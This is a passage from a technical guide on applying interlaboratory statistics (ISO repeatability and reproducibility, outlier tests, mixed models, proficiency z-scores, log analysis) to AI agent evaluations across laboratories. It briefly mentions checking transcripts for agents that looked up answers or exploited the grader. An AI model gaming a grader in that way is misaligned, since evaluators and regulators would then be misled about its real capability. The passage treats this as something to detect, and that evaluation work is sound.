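1. Repeatability: square the six standard deviations and average them. The result is s_r² = 9.0, so s_r is 3.0 points.
2. Variance of the means: the six means average 60.8. Their squared distances from that average add up to 110.0, and dividing by 5 (one less than the number of laboratories) gives 22.0.
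3. Between-laboratory variance: part of that 22.0 is run-to-run noise, because a mean of five runs still has a noise variance of 9.0/5 = 1.8. Subtracting it gives s_L² = 20.2, so s_L is 4.5 points.
4. Reproducibility: s_R² = 20.2 + 9.0 = 29.2, so s_R is 5.4 points.

The coordinator multiplies these standard deviations by 1.96 × √2, usually rounded to 2.8, to find the difference that two single runs should exceed only about 5% of the time. This limit is 8.4 points for two runs in the same laboratory and 15.1 points for two runs in different laboratories.

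Step 3 gives a negative variance when the means lie closer together than run-to-run noise alone would predict. ISO's rule is to replace it with zero. With this design, identical laboratories would produce a negative estimate slightly more than half the time. Laboratories that differ slightly will often produce one too, so an estimate of zero does not prove that the laboratories agree.

If some laboratories lose a run, the coordinator can use ISO's formulas for unequal numbers of runs or fit the same model by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which most statistics packages include.

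### How little six laboratories tell

The laboratories in the example almost certainly differ. Five times the variance of the means, divided by the repeatability variance, is 110.0/9.0 = 12.2. If the laboratories were identical, this ratio would be around 1 and would exceed 3.9 only 1% of the time.

How much they differ is far less certain. If the laboratory means are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 2.9 to 11.5 points. The formulas that Takeshita and colleagues give for the other quantities lead to these approximate intervals:

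| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability standard deviation | 3.0 | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| Between-laboratory standard deviation | 4.5 | 2.6 to 11.4 |
| Reproducibility standard deviation | 5.4 | 3.7 to 10.0 |

The limit for two laboratories, estimated at 15.1 points, could therefore be anywhere from about 10 to 28. A reader who sees only the 15.1 might wrongly dismiss a 14-point gap as normal.

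The repeatability estimate is more precise because it uses all 30 runs, while the between-laboratory estimate depends on just six means. More runs would hardly improve the between-laboratory estimate. Even with unlimited runs at the six laboratories, the true σ_L could lie between 0.62 and 2.45 times the estimate. With 15 laboratories, that range would shrink to 0.73 to 1.58 times.

### Checking for outliers

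Laboratory 6 scored almost 10 points below the average of the other five, and its runs varied the most. Before publishing any figures, the coordinator should check whether either difference is unusual enough to need an explanation.

Cochran's test checks the noise within laboratories by dividing the largest squared standard deviation by the sum of them all, which here gives 16.7/54.0 = 0.31. For six laboratories with five runs each, ISO sets the critical values at 0.480 (5% level) and 0.564 (1% level), so laboratory 6 passes. Mandel's *k* makes a similar comparison for every laboratory by dividing its standard deviation by the pooled value of 3.0. For laboratory 6, *k* is 1.36, below the 5% critical value of 1.48.

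Mandel's *h* is a laboratory's mean minus the general mean, divided by the standard deviation of all the laboratories' means. For laboratory 6 this is −8.0/4.7, or −1.71. Its magnitude exceeds the 5% critical value of 1.66 but not the 1% critical value of 1.87.

Grubbs' test uses the same ratio but has a stricter critical value of 1.887 at the 5% level, so laboratory 6 passes it. The test is stricter because it accounts for choosing the most extreme of the six laboratories, whereas the critical value for *h* applies to a single laboratory chosen in advance. In a trial of six ordinary laboratories, one would cross the critical value for *h* 30% of the time.

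Grubbs' test has little power with so few laboratories, because an extreme mean also increases the standard deviation in the denominator. If the other five means stayed the same, laboratory 6 would have to average below about 47% for its test statistic to exceed the 5% critical value, and below about 39% to exceed the 1% value. The test would miss a fault that lowered laboratory 6's mean by 10 points.

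ISO calls a result between the 5% and 1% values a straggler and a result beyond the 1% value an outlier. In both cases the coordinator first looks for a technical error, such as a miscopied score or a test of the wrong sample. If there is one, the coordinator corrects the result or, if that is impossible, discards it. The coordinator keeps unexplained stragglers but discards an unexplained outlier unless the statistician has a good reason to keep it.

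This order matters because a single laboratory can dominate the result. Without laboratory 6, the repeatability variance falls from 9.0 to 7.5 and the variance of the means from 22.0 to 8.1. This lowers s_L from 4.5 to 2.6 and the limit for two laboratories from 15.1 to 10.5 points. Which limit is better depends on what went wrong. If laboratory 6 tested an older version of the model by mistake, its scores do not belong in the trial. If it followed the instructions but its sandbox shut down builds that briefly needed extra memory, other laboratories could read the instructions the same way. The instructions would then need to be corrected, and removing the scores would make the method look more precise than it is.

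Routinely removing extreme results also biases the estimates downwards, even when nothing is wrong with them. ISO cites an IUPAC recommendation to reject no more than two ninths of the laboratories on statistical grounds, which means at most one in a trial of six. The coordinator has to disclose any removal in the report, and it is sensible to publish the figures both with and without the removed laboratory.

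Plots of *h* and *k* are more informative when the laboratories have tested several models. A laboratory with a low *h* for every model probably has a fault in something all its runs share, such as the sandbox or grader. A low *h* for only one model suggests a problem with that model's provider or its tool-call format. ISO also recommends investigating a laboratory whose *k* is consistently small. For agents, a likely cause is a cache that returns old replies.

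A histogram of the laboratories' means may show two clusters, for instance because half the laboratories used an older version of the grader. The ISO calculation assumes a single population of laboratories, so the coordinator should find out why the clusters differ before computing one σ_L for all the laboratories.

### Where the simple model breaks down

The basic ISO method covers measurements on a continuous scale with roughly normal results, but an agent's score is an average of passes and failures. With 100 tasks and a score near 60%, the difference hardly matters. It starts to matter when the score approaches 0% or 100%, because the noise in a pass-or-fail result depends on the chance of passing.

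Suppose five laboratories score 99% with a strong model, a sixth scores 92%, and all tasks are equally hard. The variance of one attempt, p(1 − p), is 0.0099 in the first five laboratories and 0.0736 in the sixth. If the observed variances match these values, Cochran's ratio is 0.60, which exceeds even the 1% critical value. The coordinator would conclude that the sixth laboratory works less carefully than the others, although its runs vary exactly as much as a score of 92% implies.

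Symmetric limits also stop making sense there, because a laboratory can score 10 points below an average of 98% but at most 2 points above it. The standard deviations from one model therefore do not apply to a much stronger or weaker one. ISO advises estimating precision separately at each level and then looking for a curve that relates it to the mean. However, each of its four suggested curves only rises or only falls, while the noise in a pass rate is typically largest near the middle of the scale. Reporting separate figures for each model, which ISO also allows, is safer.

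Another problem with short task lists is that the score can change only in large steps. When a method does not specify how many digits to report, ISO requires results in a precision experiment to be rounded no more coarsely than half the repeatability standard deviation. If the same rule applied to the steps in an agent's score, a list with the example's mix would need at least 45 tasks.

### The beta-binomial model

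Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, adapted the ISO model to measurements that can only be positive or negative. Each laboratory has its own probability of a positive result, which comes from a beta distribution. This is a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Given that probability, the laboratory's repeated results are like tosses of a biased coin. For a single result, the variances are

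σ_r² = ab / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

σ_L² = ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]

σ_R² = ab / (a + b)² = p(1 − p)

where p = a/(a + b) is the average probability over all laboratories. The last line has an odd consequence. The reproducibility variance of a single result depends only on the average pass rate, so it is the same whether the laboratories agree perfectly or not at all. The useful information is how it divides into σ_r² and σ_L².

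The estimates of σ_r² and σ_L² use the same arithmetic as the ISO method, but the beta distribution keeps every laboratory's probability between 0 and 1 and provides a basis for intervals when there are few repeats. The usual chi-squared test for differences between laboratories needs at least ten repeats in each laboratory.

In one of Takeshita and Suzuki's examples, ten laboratories each tested for *Listeria* bacteria five times. Eight detected the bacteria every time, and the other two each missed them twice. The estimated variance is 0.060 within laboratories (σ_r²) and 0.016 between them (σ_L²), so 21% of the total variance is between laboratories.

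The paper's formulas for estimating *a* and *b* need correcting before use. The sum *a* + *b* equals σ_r²/σ_L², as the text correctly derives, but the estimation formulas invert this ratio, and the worked examples repeat the error. For *Listeria*, the sum should be 0.060/0.016 = 3.75 instead of 0.27. With 0.27, the fitted model would attribute 79% of the variance to differences between laboratories.

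For agents, the model works best on one task at a time. Here are two invented tasks from a trial with six laboratories and five runs each:

| Task | Passes in each laboratory | Total | σ_r² | σ_L² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 25 of 30 | 0 | 0.167 |
| B | 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 25 of 30 | 0.167 | 0 |

Both tasks have the same pass rate. On task A all the variation is between laboratories, so the coordinator should look for a fault in the last laboratory's sandbox or grader. On task B the agent is inconsistent in every laboratory.

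Pooling all tasks would be a mistake because the model would then overestimate the noise of a run on the 100 tasks, putting it at 4.9 points instead of 3.0, as the binomial formula does. The estimate s_L would fall only from 4.5 to 4.2 points, because the laboratories differ so much. But if σ_L were really 1.5 points, overestimating the noise would typically reduce the estimate to zero.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies a related idea to the spread of pass rates across tasks. It fits a mixture of beta distributions to the results of a few attempts per task and uses it to predict success over many more. On one set of 30 tasks, with five attempts at each, this method predicted results over 60 attempts with an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 12.9 points for a simple calculation from each task's observed pass rate. The simple calculation did better on that set when predicting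 results over no more attempts than had been observed. Laboratories that ran each task five times can therefore compute pass^5 directly, but would need a model of this kind for pass^60.

### The logistic mixed model

A logistic mixed model analyses every task and laboratory together. It starts from the chance that laboratory *i* passes a given task, converted to log-odds, and writes it as a sum:

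general level + task + laboratory + laboratory–task

This sum has the same form as in generalizability theory, with laboratories in place of scaffolds, so the last term covers tasks on which a laboratory does unexpectedly well or badly. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as the general level, with effects that it treats as random draws and describes by their variances.

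Working in log-odds solves the problem at the ends of the scale. Suppose a laboratory's setup lowers the log-odds of passing by 0.5 on every task. A 50% chance of passing becomes 38%, and a 95% chance becomes 92%. On the earlier invented list, with its 36 uncertain tasks, the score would fall by 4.4 points. The same setup would lower the score by less on a much easier list with fewer uncertain tasks. A laboratory effect measured in log-odds is therefore more likely to hold for several models than one measured in points.

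The laboratory–task term helps explain a low score. Laboratory 6 could be 10 points behind because its agent does slightly worse on many tasks or because ten tasks never work in its sandbox. The mean would be the same in both cases, and the ISO calculation would put the difference into L_i. The mixed model would show a large laboratory effect in the first case and a few large laboratory–task effects in the second.

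*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency as NIST AI 800-3, recommends this family of models for AI benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Laboratories that share a task list compare benchmark accuracy.

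NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes results for 22 language models on three question sets. The common formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gave intervals much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals with similar estimates. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, though there are some ways to check them using the model.

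NIST also used the statistical model to separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems. On the table problems, their answers were more consistent between attempts, but their success varied more from question to question. Two benchmarks with the same average score can therefore differ in repeatability, so a coordinator should not use one benchmark's σ_r for the other.

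NIST's data come from questions, so a ring trial of agents would need to add the laboratory terms. HiBayES, the framework behind the government institutes' joint test of agents, can fit models of this type. But with six laboratories, the fitted variance may depend heavily on the assumption that the laboratories' effects are normally distributed. A coordinator can compute the ISO figures first and compare them with the mixed model's predictions in points. If the two disagree for scores in the middle of the scale, the fit is probably faulty.

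Laboratories could also differ in how much their scores rise with a larger token limit. *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies* (Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki, 2026) addresses the equivalent problem in toxicology with a mixed model that gives each laboratory its own baseline and slope. In a trial with five laboratories, measurements of total protein in fluid from rats' lungs differed between laboratories in baseline but had similar slopes, while measurements of an enzyme differed in both. If agent scores differed only in baseline, a comparison at one token limit would be enough, but if they also differed in slope, σ_L would depend on the limit. The model assumes a straight line, which may not hold for agents because extra tokens eventually stop helping.

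### Bootstrap intervals

The intervals for the six laboratories assume normally distributed effects. A bootstrap avoids this assumption by treating the observed results as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from them. In the version that Takeshita and colleagues recommend for intervals, a computer

1. draws six laboratories at random from the six, so that some may appear twice and others not at all;
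2. draws five runs in the same way from each selected laboratory;
3. calculates the variances from this new table;
4. repeats the whole procedure, for example 1,000 times.

The spread of the 1,000 results indicates the uncertainty. The researchers combine this with the "bias-corrected and accelerated" method, which shifts the ends of the interval to allow for bias and skewness. Resampling only the runs and keeping every laboratory gives intervals that are too narrow, because it ignores the role of chance in which laboratories joined.

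Takeshita and colleagues tested these methods in simulations with 3 to 50 laboratories and 3 to 50 runs in each. The two-stage version gave the most reliable intervals. They prefer to compute the estimates by redrawing only the runs within each laboratory and then correcting the result. With five runs, redrawing makes the repeatability variance 20% too small on average, so they multiply it by 5/4. ISO's ordinary estimates are unbiased before any negative values are replaced with zero, so a coordinator gains more from the bootstrap's intervals than from its estimates.

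The methods performed worse with very few laboratories or when variation between laboratories dominated. The six-laboratory example has both problems, and its between-laboratory variance is 2.2 times the repeatability variance, slightly above the highest ratio in the simulations. Laboratory 6 would also be missing from about a third of the redrawn samples, and those samples would show much better agreement than the rest. Redrawing also cannot account for faults that none of the six laboratories had but another laboratory might.

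### Belz's measure of reproducibility

Researchers in language processing often have only a few repeated scores, on scales that differ from one test to another. Belz proposed expressing their spread as a percentage of their mean, with a correction for small samples:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/m

Here *n* is the number of scores, *m* is their mean and *s\** is their standard deviation, corrected for its tendency to be too small in small samples. CV* is 3.8 for the eight text-classifier scores mentioned earlier and 8.4 for the means of the six laboratories.

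CV* is easy to compute and has no units, which helps in comparing studies. It suits pass rates less well because its value changes depending on whether the laboratories count passes or failures. On average, 39.2% of attempts at the six laboratories failed, and the CV* of the failure rates is 13.1, which differs from the CV* of the pass rates even though both describe the same results. CV* also becomes very large for weak models, because a standard deviation of 2 points is about 3% of a score of 60% but half of a score of 4%.

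Belz estimates the effect of changed conditions by subtracting the repeatability coefficient from the reproducibility coefficient, with the same number of scores in each. Under the ISO model, the between-laboratory variance is the reproducibility variance minus the repeatability variance. In the example, subtracting the standard deviations instead gives 5.4 − 3.0 = 2.4 points, about half the between-laboratory standard deviation of 4.5. A coordinator who reports CV* should therefore also publish the mean and the standard deviations in points, so that readers can subtract the variances.

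## Judging individual laboratories with a proficiency test

The precision figures for the six laboratories show how much laboratories differ in general, but not whether laboratory 6, with its mean score of 52.8%, works well enough for the people who rely on its results. A coordinator can judge that by running a proficiency test and scaling each laboratory's distance from the assigned value by the acceptable deviation.

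### The z, z′ and En scores

The statistical methods are in ISO 13528, *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2022). The most common score is

z = (x − x_pt) / σ_pt

where x is the laboratory's result, x_pt is the assigned value and σ_pt is the allowed standard deviation, which ISO calls the "standard deviation for proficiency assessment". It describes how widely results would spread among laboratories that all met the requirements.

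Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* (2024) gives the usual limits for z scores. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, an absolute value between 2 and 3 is a warning, and an absolute value of 3 or more requires action. If competent laboratories' results are normally distributed with standard deviation σ_pt, about 5% of their z scores will fall outside ±2 and 0.3% outside ±3.

This formula treats the assigned value as exact. If its standard uncertainty, u, is more than 0.3 times σ_pt, Eurachem recommends a modified score with the same limits:

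z′ = (x − x_pt) / √(σ_pt² + u²)

The En score needs no allowed standard deviation. It divides the difference by the combined uncertainty of the two values:

En = (x − x_pt) / √(U_x² + U_pt²)

Each U is an expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard uncertainty. A result passes if En lies between −1 and 1. The score therefore tests whether the laboratory's claimed uncertainty is large enough to explain its deviation.

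### Scoring laboratory 6

The coordinator can use the participants' own results to set both the assigned value and the allowed standard deviation. The median of the six means, 61.7, is a suitable assigned value because a single extreme laboratory hardly affects it. To set the standard deviation, the coordinator finds the median distance of the six means from 61.7, which is 2.8, and multiplies it by 1.483 to make it comparable to an ordinary standard deviation. This gives a robust standard deviation of 4.15 points. The laboratory with a mean of 52.8 then has z = (52.8 − 61.7)/4.15 = −2.14, which counts as a warning.

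The assigned value is also uncertain. Eurachem gives its standard uncertainty as 1.25 times the robust standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results. Here that is 2.1 points, which is half the allowed standard deviation and too large to ignore. Including it in the score gives z′ = −1.91, which passes.

The verdict changes again if the coordinator sets the allowed standard deviation at 3 points or uses En:

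| Score | Laboratory 6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| z, allowed standard deviation of 4.15 | −2.14 | Warning |
| z′, allowed standard deviation of 4.15 | −1.91 | Acceptable |
| z, allowed standard deviation of 3 | −2.97 | Warning |
| z′, allowed standard deviation of 3 | −2.42 | Warning |
| En, uncertainty from the laboratory's own five runs | −1.59 | Fail |

A coordinator who chose the score after seeing the results could therefore choose the verdict too.

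One weakness of En is that unstable measurements or a poor reference item make it easier to pass, as Frahm and Wright (2022) point out in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*. Laboratory 6 would claim an expanded uncertainty of 3.7 points from its five runs. If it had claimed 8 points, the same score would have passed, with an En of −0.98. Frahm and Wright apply newer criteria that also allow an "inconclusive" verdict, which would change some past passes.

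With so few laboratories, one laboratory's z depends heavily on chance variation in the others' scores. If laboratory 3 had averaged 60.0 instead of 58.6, a change that run-to-run noise could easily produce, the robust standard deviation would have been 3.1 and laboratory 6's z would have been −2.86. When the assigned value and σ_pt both come from the participants' results, the ratio of u to σ_pt is 1.25/√p, where p is the number of laboratories, so it falls below 0.3 only with 18 or more laboratories. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Statistical Manual* (2024) accepts a consensus value from as few as six results, but Thompson and colleagues consider the uncertainty undesirably high with fewer than about 15.

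Thompson and colleagues also advise against z′, because it hides that the assigned value is too uncertain. They prefer to label the ordinary z-scores as provisional or, if the uncertainty is larger still, to issue none. A trial with six laboratories is better suited to estimating precision and finding faults than to passing or failing any of them.

### Choosing the allowed standard deviation

Using the participants' own spread as the allowance has a more basic flaw. Thompson and colleagues note that about 95% of participants then receive an acceptable score, even if all of them perform badly. They recommend setting σ_pt by what users of the results need and publishing it before the round. The value should balance the cost of more precise measurements against the cost of wrong decisions.

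Suppose a rule applies to models that score at least 50%. If laboratories' results for a model with a true score of 56% have a standard deviation of 3 points, about 2% of evaluations will wrongly put the model below the threshold, compared with about 12% if the standard deviation is 5 points. A regulator who can accept a 2% error rate but not 12% has a reason to set σ_pt at 3 points.

The requirement also has to be achievable, which can be checked against the results of an earlier ring trial. If σ_r is 3 points, the variation in a single run already equals the whole allowance, leaving no room for differences between laboratories. But if the earlier trial found a σ_L of 2 and a σ_r of 3, the means of five runs would have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²/5), or 2.4 points, and most laboratories could meet a limit based on 3.

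The limits of 2 and 3 are conventions, and Thompson and colleagues say a laboratory should be almost as worried by a score of 2.9 as by one of 3.1. This applies to Laboratory 6's score of −2.97. They also advise against ranking laboratories by z-score, since ranks vary more from round to round than the scores do, and against routinely combining scores from different tests. A laboratory that always fails on one benchmark could still have an acceptable average score.

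### When most laboratories elicit too little

The main objection to a consensus value is that most laboratories may be wrong in the same direction. This is a serious possibility in capability testing because many mistakes lower a score. For example, a scaffold may discard the model's reasoning, or a time limit may end attempts that were going well. Suppose nine laboratories score about 50% with a model and a tenth, with a better scaffold, scores 65%. If the allowed standard deviation is 3 points, the tenth laboratory gets a z of 5, the same as a laboratory that scores 65% because its grader accepts wrong answers. If the tenth laboratory's score is valid, it is the most informative of the ten, because it shows that the model can do more than the others found.

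Chemists have a similar problem when laboratories fail to extract all of a substance from a sample. Under the Australian manual, organizers lower the z-scores of high results if the consensus is at most 80% of the amount they added. Suppose they added 100 units, the consensus is 70 and the allowed standard deviation is 10% of the value. A laboratory that reports 95 would have a z-score of 3.6, but the organizers reduce it to 2.0. They don't reduce the scores of results above 120 units, which is two allowed standard deviations above the added amount.

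The added amount has no known equivalent for agents, because nobody knows the most a model can do. A coordinator can instead verify an unusually high score before judging it. Another laboratory could run the same setup on held-back tasks and check the transcripts for signs that the agent looked up answers or exploited the grader. If the score is confirmed, the coordinator should report how far the other laboratories fell short of it instead of giving the highest-scoring laboratory a failing z-score.

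This applies when laboratories choose their own elicitation. If they all run a locked package, a high score is as much a sign of a fault as a low one, so the ordinary z-score is appropriate.

Thompson and colleagues defend consensus values from long experience in chemistry. There, these values usually come very close to independent reference values, and a bias shared by most participants is rare except in small groups that use the same method. Agent evaluators may well be such a group, because there are few of them and many use the same open-source scaffolds. The record from chemistry therefore only weakly supports using consensus values for agent evaluations.

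### Other sources for the assigned value

ISO 13528 also allows values that do not depend on the participants, and says that they generally have advantages. For agents, there are two practical alternatives to consensus:

| Assigned value | What a deviation can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' median | Disagreement with other laboratories | Hides faults that most laboratories share |
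| Expert laboratory's score | Difference from one careful evaluation | Includes the expert's own errors |
| Scripted agent's known result | Faults in the sandbox, harness or grader | Leaves out the model, scaffold and provider |

An expert laboratory can reduce run-to-run noise by repeating the evaluation. If σ_r and the allowed standard deviation are both 3 points, it needs 12 runs to bring the uncertainty from noise below the limit of 0.3 times the allowed standard deviation, or 0.9 points. More runs do not reduce its own laboratory effect. Several experts could check one another, though Thompson and colleagues warn that experts who use routine procedures are no more accurate on average than the other participants. If the expert is the model's developer, it also has an interest in the score the other laboratories are judged against.

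Agent scores depend on the scaffold, so the coordinator has to define the procedure used to set an expert value. Thompson and colleagues ask for this whenever a result depends on the method, and participants must know the procedure in advance.

The scripted agent gives the most certain reference value. A laboratory that reports even one unplanned pass or failure has made an identifiable error, so the test needs no allowed standard deviation. But passing this test does not show that the laboratory can evaluate a real model. For example, a scripted agent cannot reveal that a provider is cutting replies short. *Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, Marrington and colleagues) describes the general problem for medical laboratories, where proficiency testing is called external quality assessment (EQA). A reference value can reveal a laboratory's bias only if the test sample behaves like a patient's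 sample.

Another option is to compare each laboratory only with others that use the same method. A later part of *Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues, 2025) notes that organizers may define such peer groups differently. Comparing OpenHands users only with one another would also remove the effect of any weakness in OpenHands from their scores. With six laboratories, each group might have only two or three members.

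A sensible first scheme would test each laboratory's infrastructure with the scripted agent, and compare its score for a real model in a locked package with an expert value. The scheme could also report the participants' median for information, but not use it to fail any laboratory.

### Extra effort and copying

Laboratories use good scores to impress customers and accreditation assessors, so they have a reason to take more care over test rounds than over routine work. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they normally analyse each sample once. An agent laboratory that did this would appear more precise in the test than it is in its work for customers.

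*Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), from CMS, the agency that oversees medical laboratories in the United States, says that laboratories must test proficiency samples the same number of times as patient samples, with the same staff and equipment. An agent scheme could require the same and check the number of runs in the logs. A blind test would give stronger evidence, because a laboratory cannot prepare for a test it does not know about. A cooperating customer could run one by ordering an ordinary evaluation of a model and passing the result to the coordinator.

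A laboratory can also match the consensus by copying other laboratories' results instead of doing good work. Eurachem's *Collusion and Falsification in PT* says that precise data on how often this happens are hard to obtain. Thompson and colleagues suggest announcing that some rounds may contain more than one version of the sample, so that participants cannot compare results directly. For agents, the coordinator could give each laboratory a scripted agent with a different list of planned failures. If a laboratory reported the failures on another's list, the coordinator would know it had copied.

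CMS forbids laboratories to discuss their results before the deadline or to send test samples to one another for any reason. Penalties include fines, loss of the laboratory's certificate and a two-year ban on its owner or director. Agent evaluators often debug together, as the government institutes did, so a scheme would need a clear rule for when they must stop.

### What follows a failure

In US medical testing, a laboratory that fails one round must find and correct the cause and check whether patients' results were affected. Failing the same test in two consecutive rounds, or in two out of three, counts as unsuccessful performance. The first time, CMS may allow training and technical help instead of a sanction. After a repeat, the laboratory may have to stop offering that test, and it can resume only after correcting the problem and passing two consecutive rounds.

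Waiting for a second failure protects competent laboratories from bad luck. Such a laboratory, with a 5% chance of a z beyond 2 in each round, will have two or more in three rounds only 0.7% of the time. But this rule also detects biased laboratories more slowly. A laboratory with a constant bias of two allowed standard deviations exceeds the limit in half of all rounds, so the rule would catch it in the first three rounds only half the time.

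An agent laboratory that fails a proficiency test should review the scores it has published since it last passed. Buchta and colleagues advise checking first for clerical errors, such as a wrongly copied result, and then looking for the root cause. A fault in a shared grader could affect many more published scores than a misconfigured copy of one model.

A laboratory can also pass without being graded. According to CMS, when medical laboratories' results do not agree well enough to give a consensus, the organizers leave the sample ungraded and the laboratories receive an artificial score of 100%. Readers of a list of passes should therefore check which rounds were graded.

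### Accreditation of AI evaluators

Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that an organization is competent to do particular work. Testing laboratories can seek it under ISO/IEC 17025, and organizers of proficiency tests under ISO/IEC 17043. Neither standard is specific to AI. In analytical chemistry, accreditation bodies require laboratories to take part in proficiency tests.

The joint tests by government AI institutes were not proficiency tests, because the institutes did not judge one another against limits set in advance. It is uncertain whether, by December 2026, any national body had accredited a laboratory specifically for agent evaluations or any organizer ran a proficiency scheme for them. A customer can check a claim of accreditation by asking for its scope, the list of tests it covers. Accreditation for ordinary software testing would not show that a laboratory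 can elicit an agent's capabilities.

ISO/IEC 17043 would require the organizer of a future scheme to have statistical expertise. ISO 13528 adds that experience with comparisons between laboratories is very important, even for someone with an advanced degree in statistics.

Laboratories can start without a formal scheme. When a medical test has no compulsory proficiency scheme, CMS requires laboratories to verify the test's accuracy at least twice a year, and suggests splitting a patient's sample with another laboratory. Two laboratories that test AI agents could similarly exchange a locked package and a scripted agent every six months.

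## Finding the cause when two laboratories disagree

In the invented ring trial, laboratory 6 averaged 52.8%, almost 10 points below the average of the other five. The outlier tests and z-scores describe how unusual that is, but they don't tell its staff what to repair. To find the cause, the staff can work through five steps with a laboratory that scored near the average:

1. Check that both laboratories used the same versions and task list.
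2. Compare the results task by task.
3. Read the logs of the tasks on which the results differ.
4. Sort the failures by cause.
5. Exchange one component at a time and run the affected tasks again.

The first four steps need no new agent runs. They largely follow the debugging rules in Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)*. Harbor is an open-source harness that began as software for Terminal-Bench, and the guide is for AI agents that move other benchmarks into it. Whoever moves a benchmark may also have to explain why two setups give the same agent different scores.

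### Versions and task lists

Harbor requires both sides to use the same agent version, dated model name, installation commands, launch command, tools, prompts and limits. It warns against names such as "latest", which may refer to different software on different days. Laboratories should take these details from the logs where possible, because a configuration file shows only what someone intended to run.

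Differences in the task list can change scores substantially. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. For example, some expected answers broke the airline's own written policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Two laboratories could therefore report results 19 percentage points apart just because one had removed these tasks.

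### Comparing results task by task

Two laboratories can have the same average and still disagree on many tasks. If each passes 61 of 100 tasks, they may have as few as 22 passes in common. One of them might have a sandbox that breaks eight tasks and a lenient grader that wrongly passes eight others, leaving its average unchanged. When the averages differ, a task-by-task comparison shows whether the gap comes from a few tasks or from the whole list. A missing package usually breaks a few tasks completely, while a poor prompt may slightly lower the chance of success on many.

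Harbor recommends listing the tasks that only one laboratory solved. The disagreements suggest noise if they split roughly evenly between the laboratories, and a fault if the split is lopsided. This test is weak with one run per laboratory. On the invented list, two identical laboratories would disagree on about 18 tasks, each solving about nine that the other did not. If another eight tasks never worked in one laboratory, the split would be 17 to 9, but chance alone would split 26 disagreements at least that unevenly 17% of the time.

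Repeated runs make such a fault much easier to see. Suppose laboratory 6 failed eight tasks in all five runs, while the other laboratories almost always passed them. An agent with a 95% chance of passing a task would fail all five runs only about three times in ten million. But five failures mean little on a task that the agent passes half the time. The list has 36 such tasks, so each laboratory can expect to fail about one of them in all five runs by chance. The staff therefore need the other laboratories' pass rates as well as their own.

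The eight tasks account for about 8 of the almost 10 points. The remaining gap is small compared with the differences among the other five laboratories.

### Reading the logs

The staff now have 40 failed attempts to examine instead of all 500. They can compare each failed attempt with a successful one from another laboratory and look for the event that made it fail. In this example, they find in the logs that the system killed a program in each failed attempt because the container had exceeded its memory limit.

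The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and others have published joint guidance on this work. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, advise evaluators to

1. define the purpose of the analysis;
2. organize the logs in a database;
3. explore them, partly by hand;
4. turn the purpose into a question about specific signals;
5. build a "scanner", an automated search for those signals;
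6. check the scanner against human labels;
7. use the results.

They recommend dealing with environment faults first, because these can distort any conclusion about the agent. Useful logs to sample include attempts that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and failures on easy tasks by agents that solved harder ones. Keyword searches, like the one the government institutes used to find environment faults, work well for fixed error messages. The searches worked poorly for refusals, which models phrased in many ways.

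Kirgis and colleagues add that the logs must contain everything needed to answer the question. For laboratory 6, that includes events in the sandbox, because the agent's transcript may show only that a command stopped. They also advise counting how often a suspected cause occurs in successful attempts. If containers at the other laboratories ran out of memory just as often but the agents recovered and passed, the memory shortage would be a weaker explanation.

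Language models can read far more logs than people can, but their accuracy depends on the question. Dubois and colleagues measured this accuracy for refusals, and Kirgis and colleagues measured it for faulty airline tasks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, had a model sort agents' failures into 12 types. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged cases that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the model flagged. F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. Cohen's κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

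| What the model looked for | Model | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Language-model scanner | F1 0.998 |
| Faulty airline tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Precision 0.73, recall 0.96 |
| Faulty airline tasks | GPT-5 | Precision 0.66, recall 0.92 |
| Twelve types of failure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | κ 0.51 |

The refusal result comes from 400 samples that a researcher on the project labelled. The team later changed its definition of an indirect refusal, so the result is based on the earlier definition.

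GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty airline tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones, so 66% of its flags were correct. If only 10% of the tasks were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, about 18% would be correct. People also disagree. Two human teams gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 airline tasks, and the two annotators who labelled types of failure had a κ of 0.66.

A laboratory should therefore have a person check the flags before it changes anything. It should also use the same model and instructions to read both laboratories' logs, because a difference in models or instructions could be mistaken for a difference between the laboratories.

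### Exchanging one component at a time

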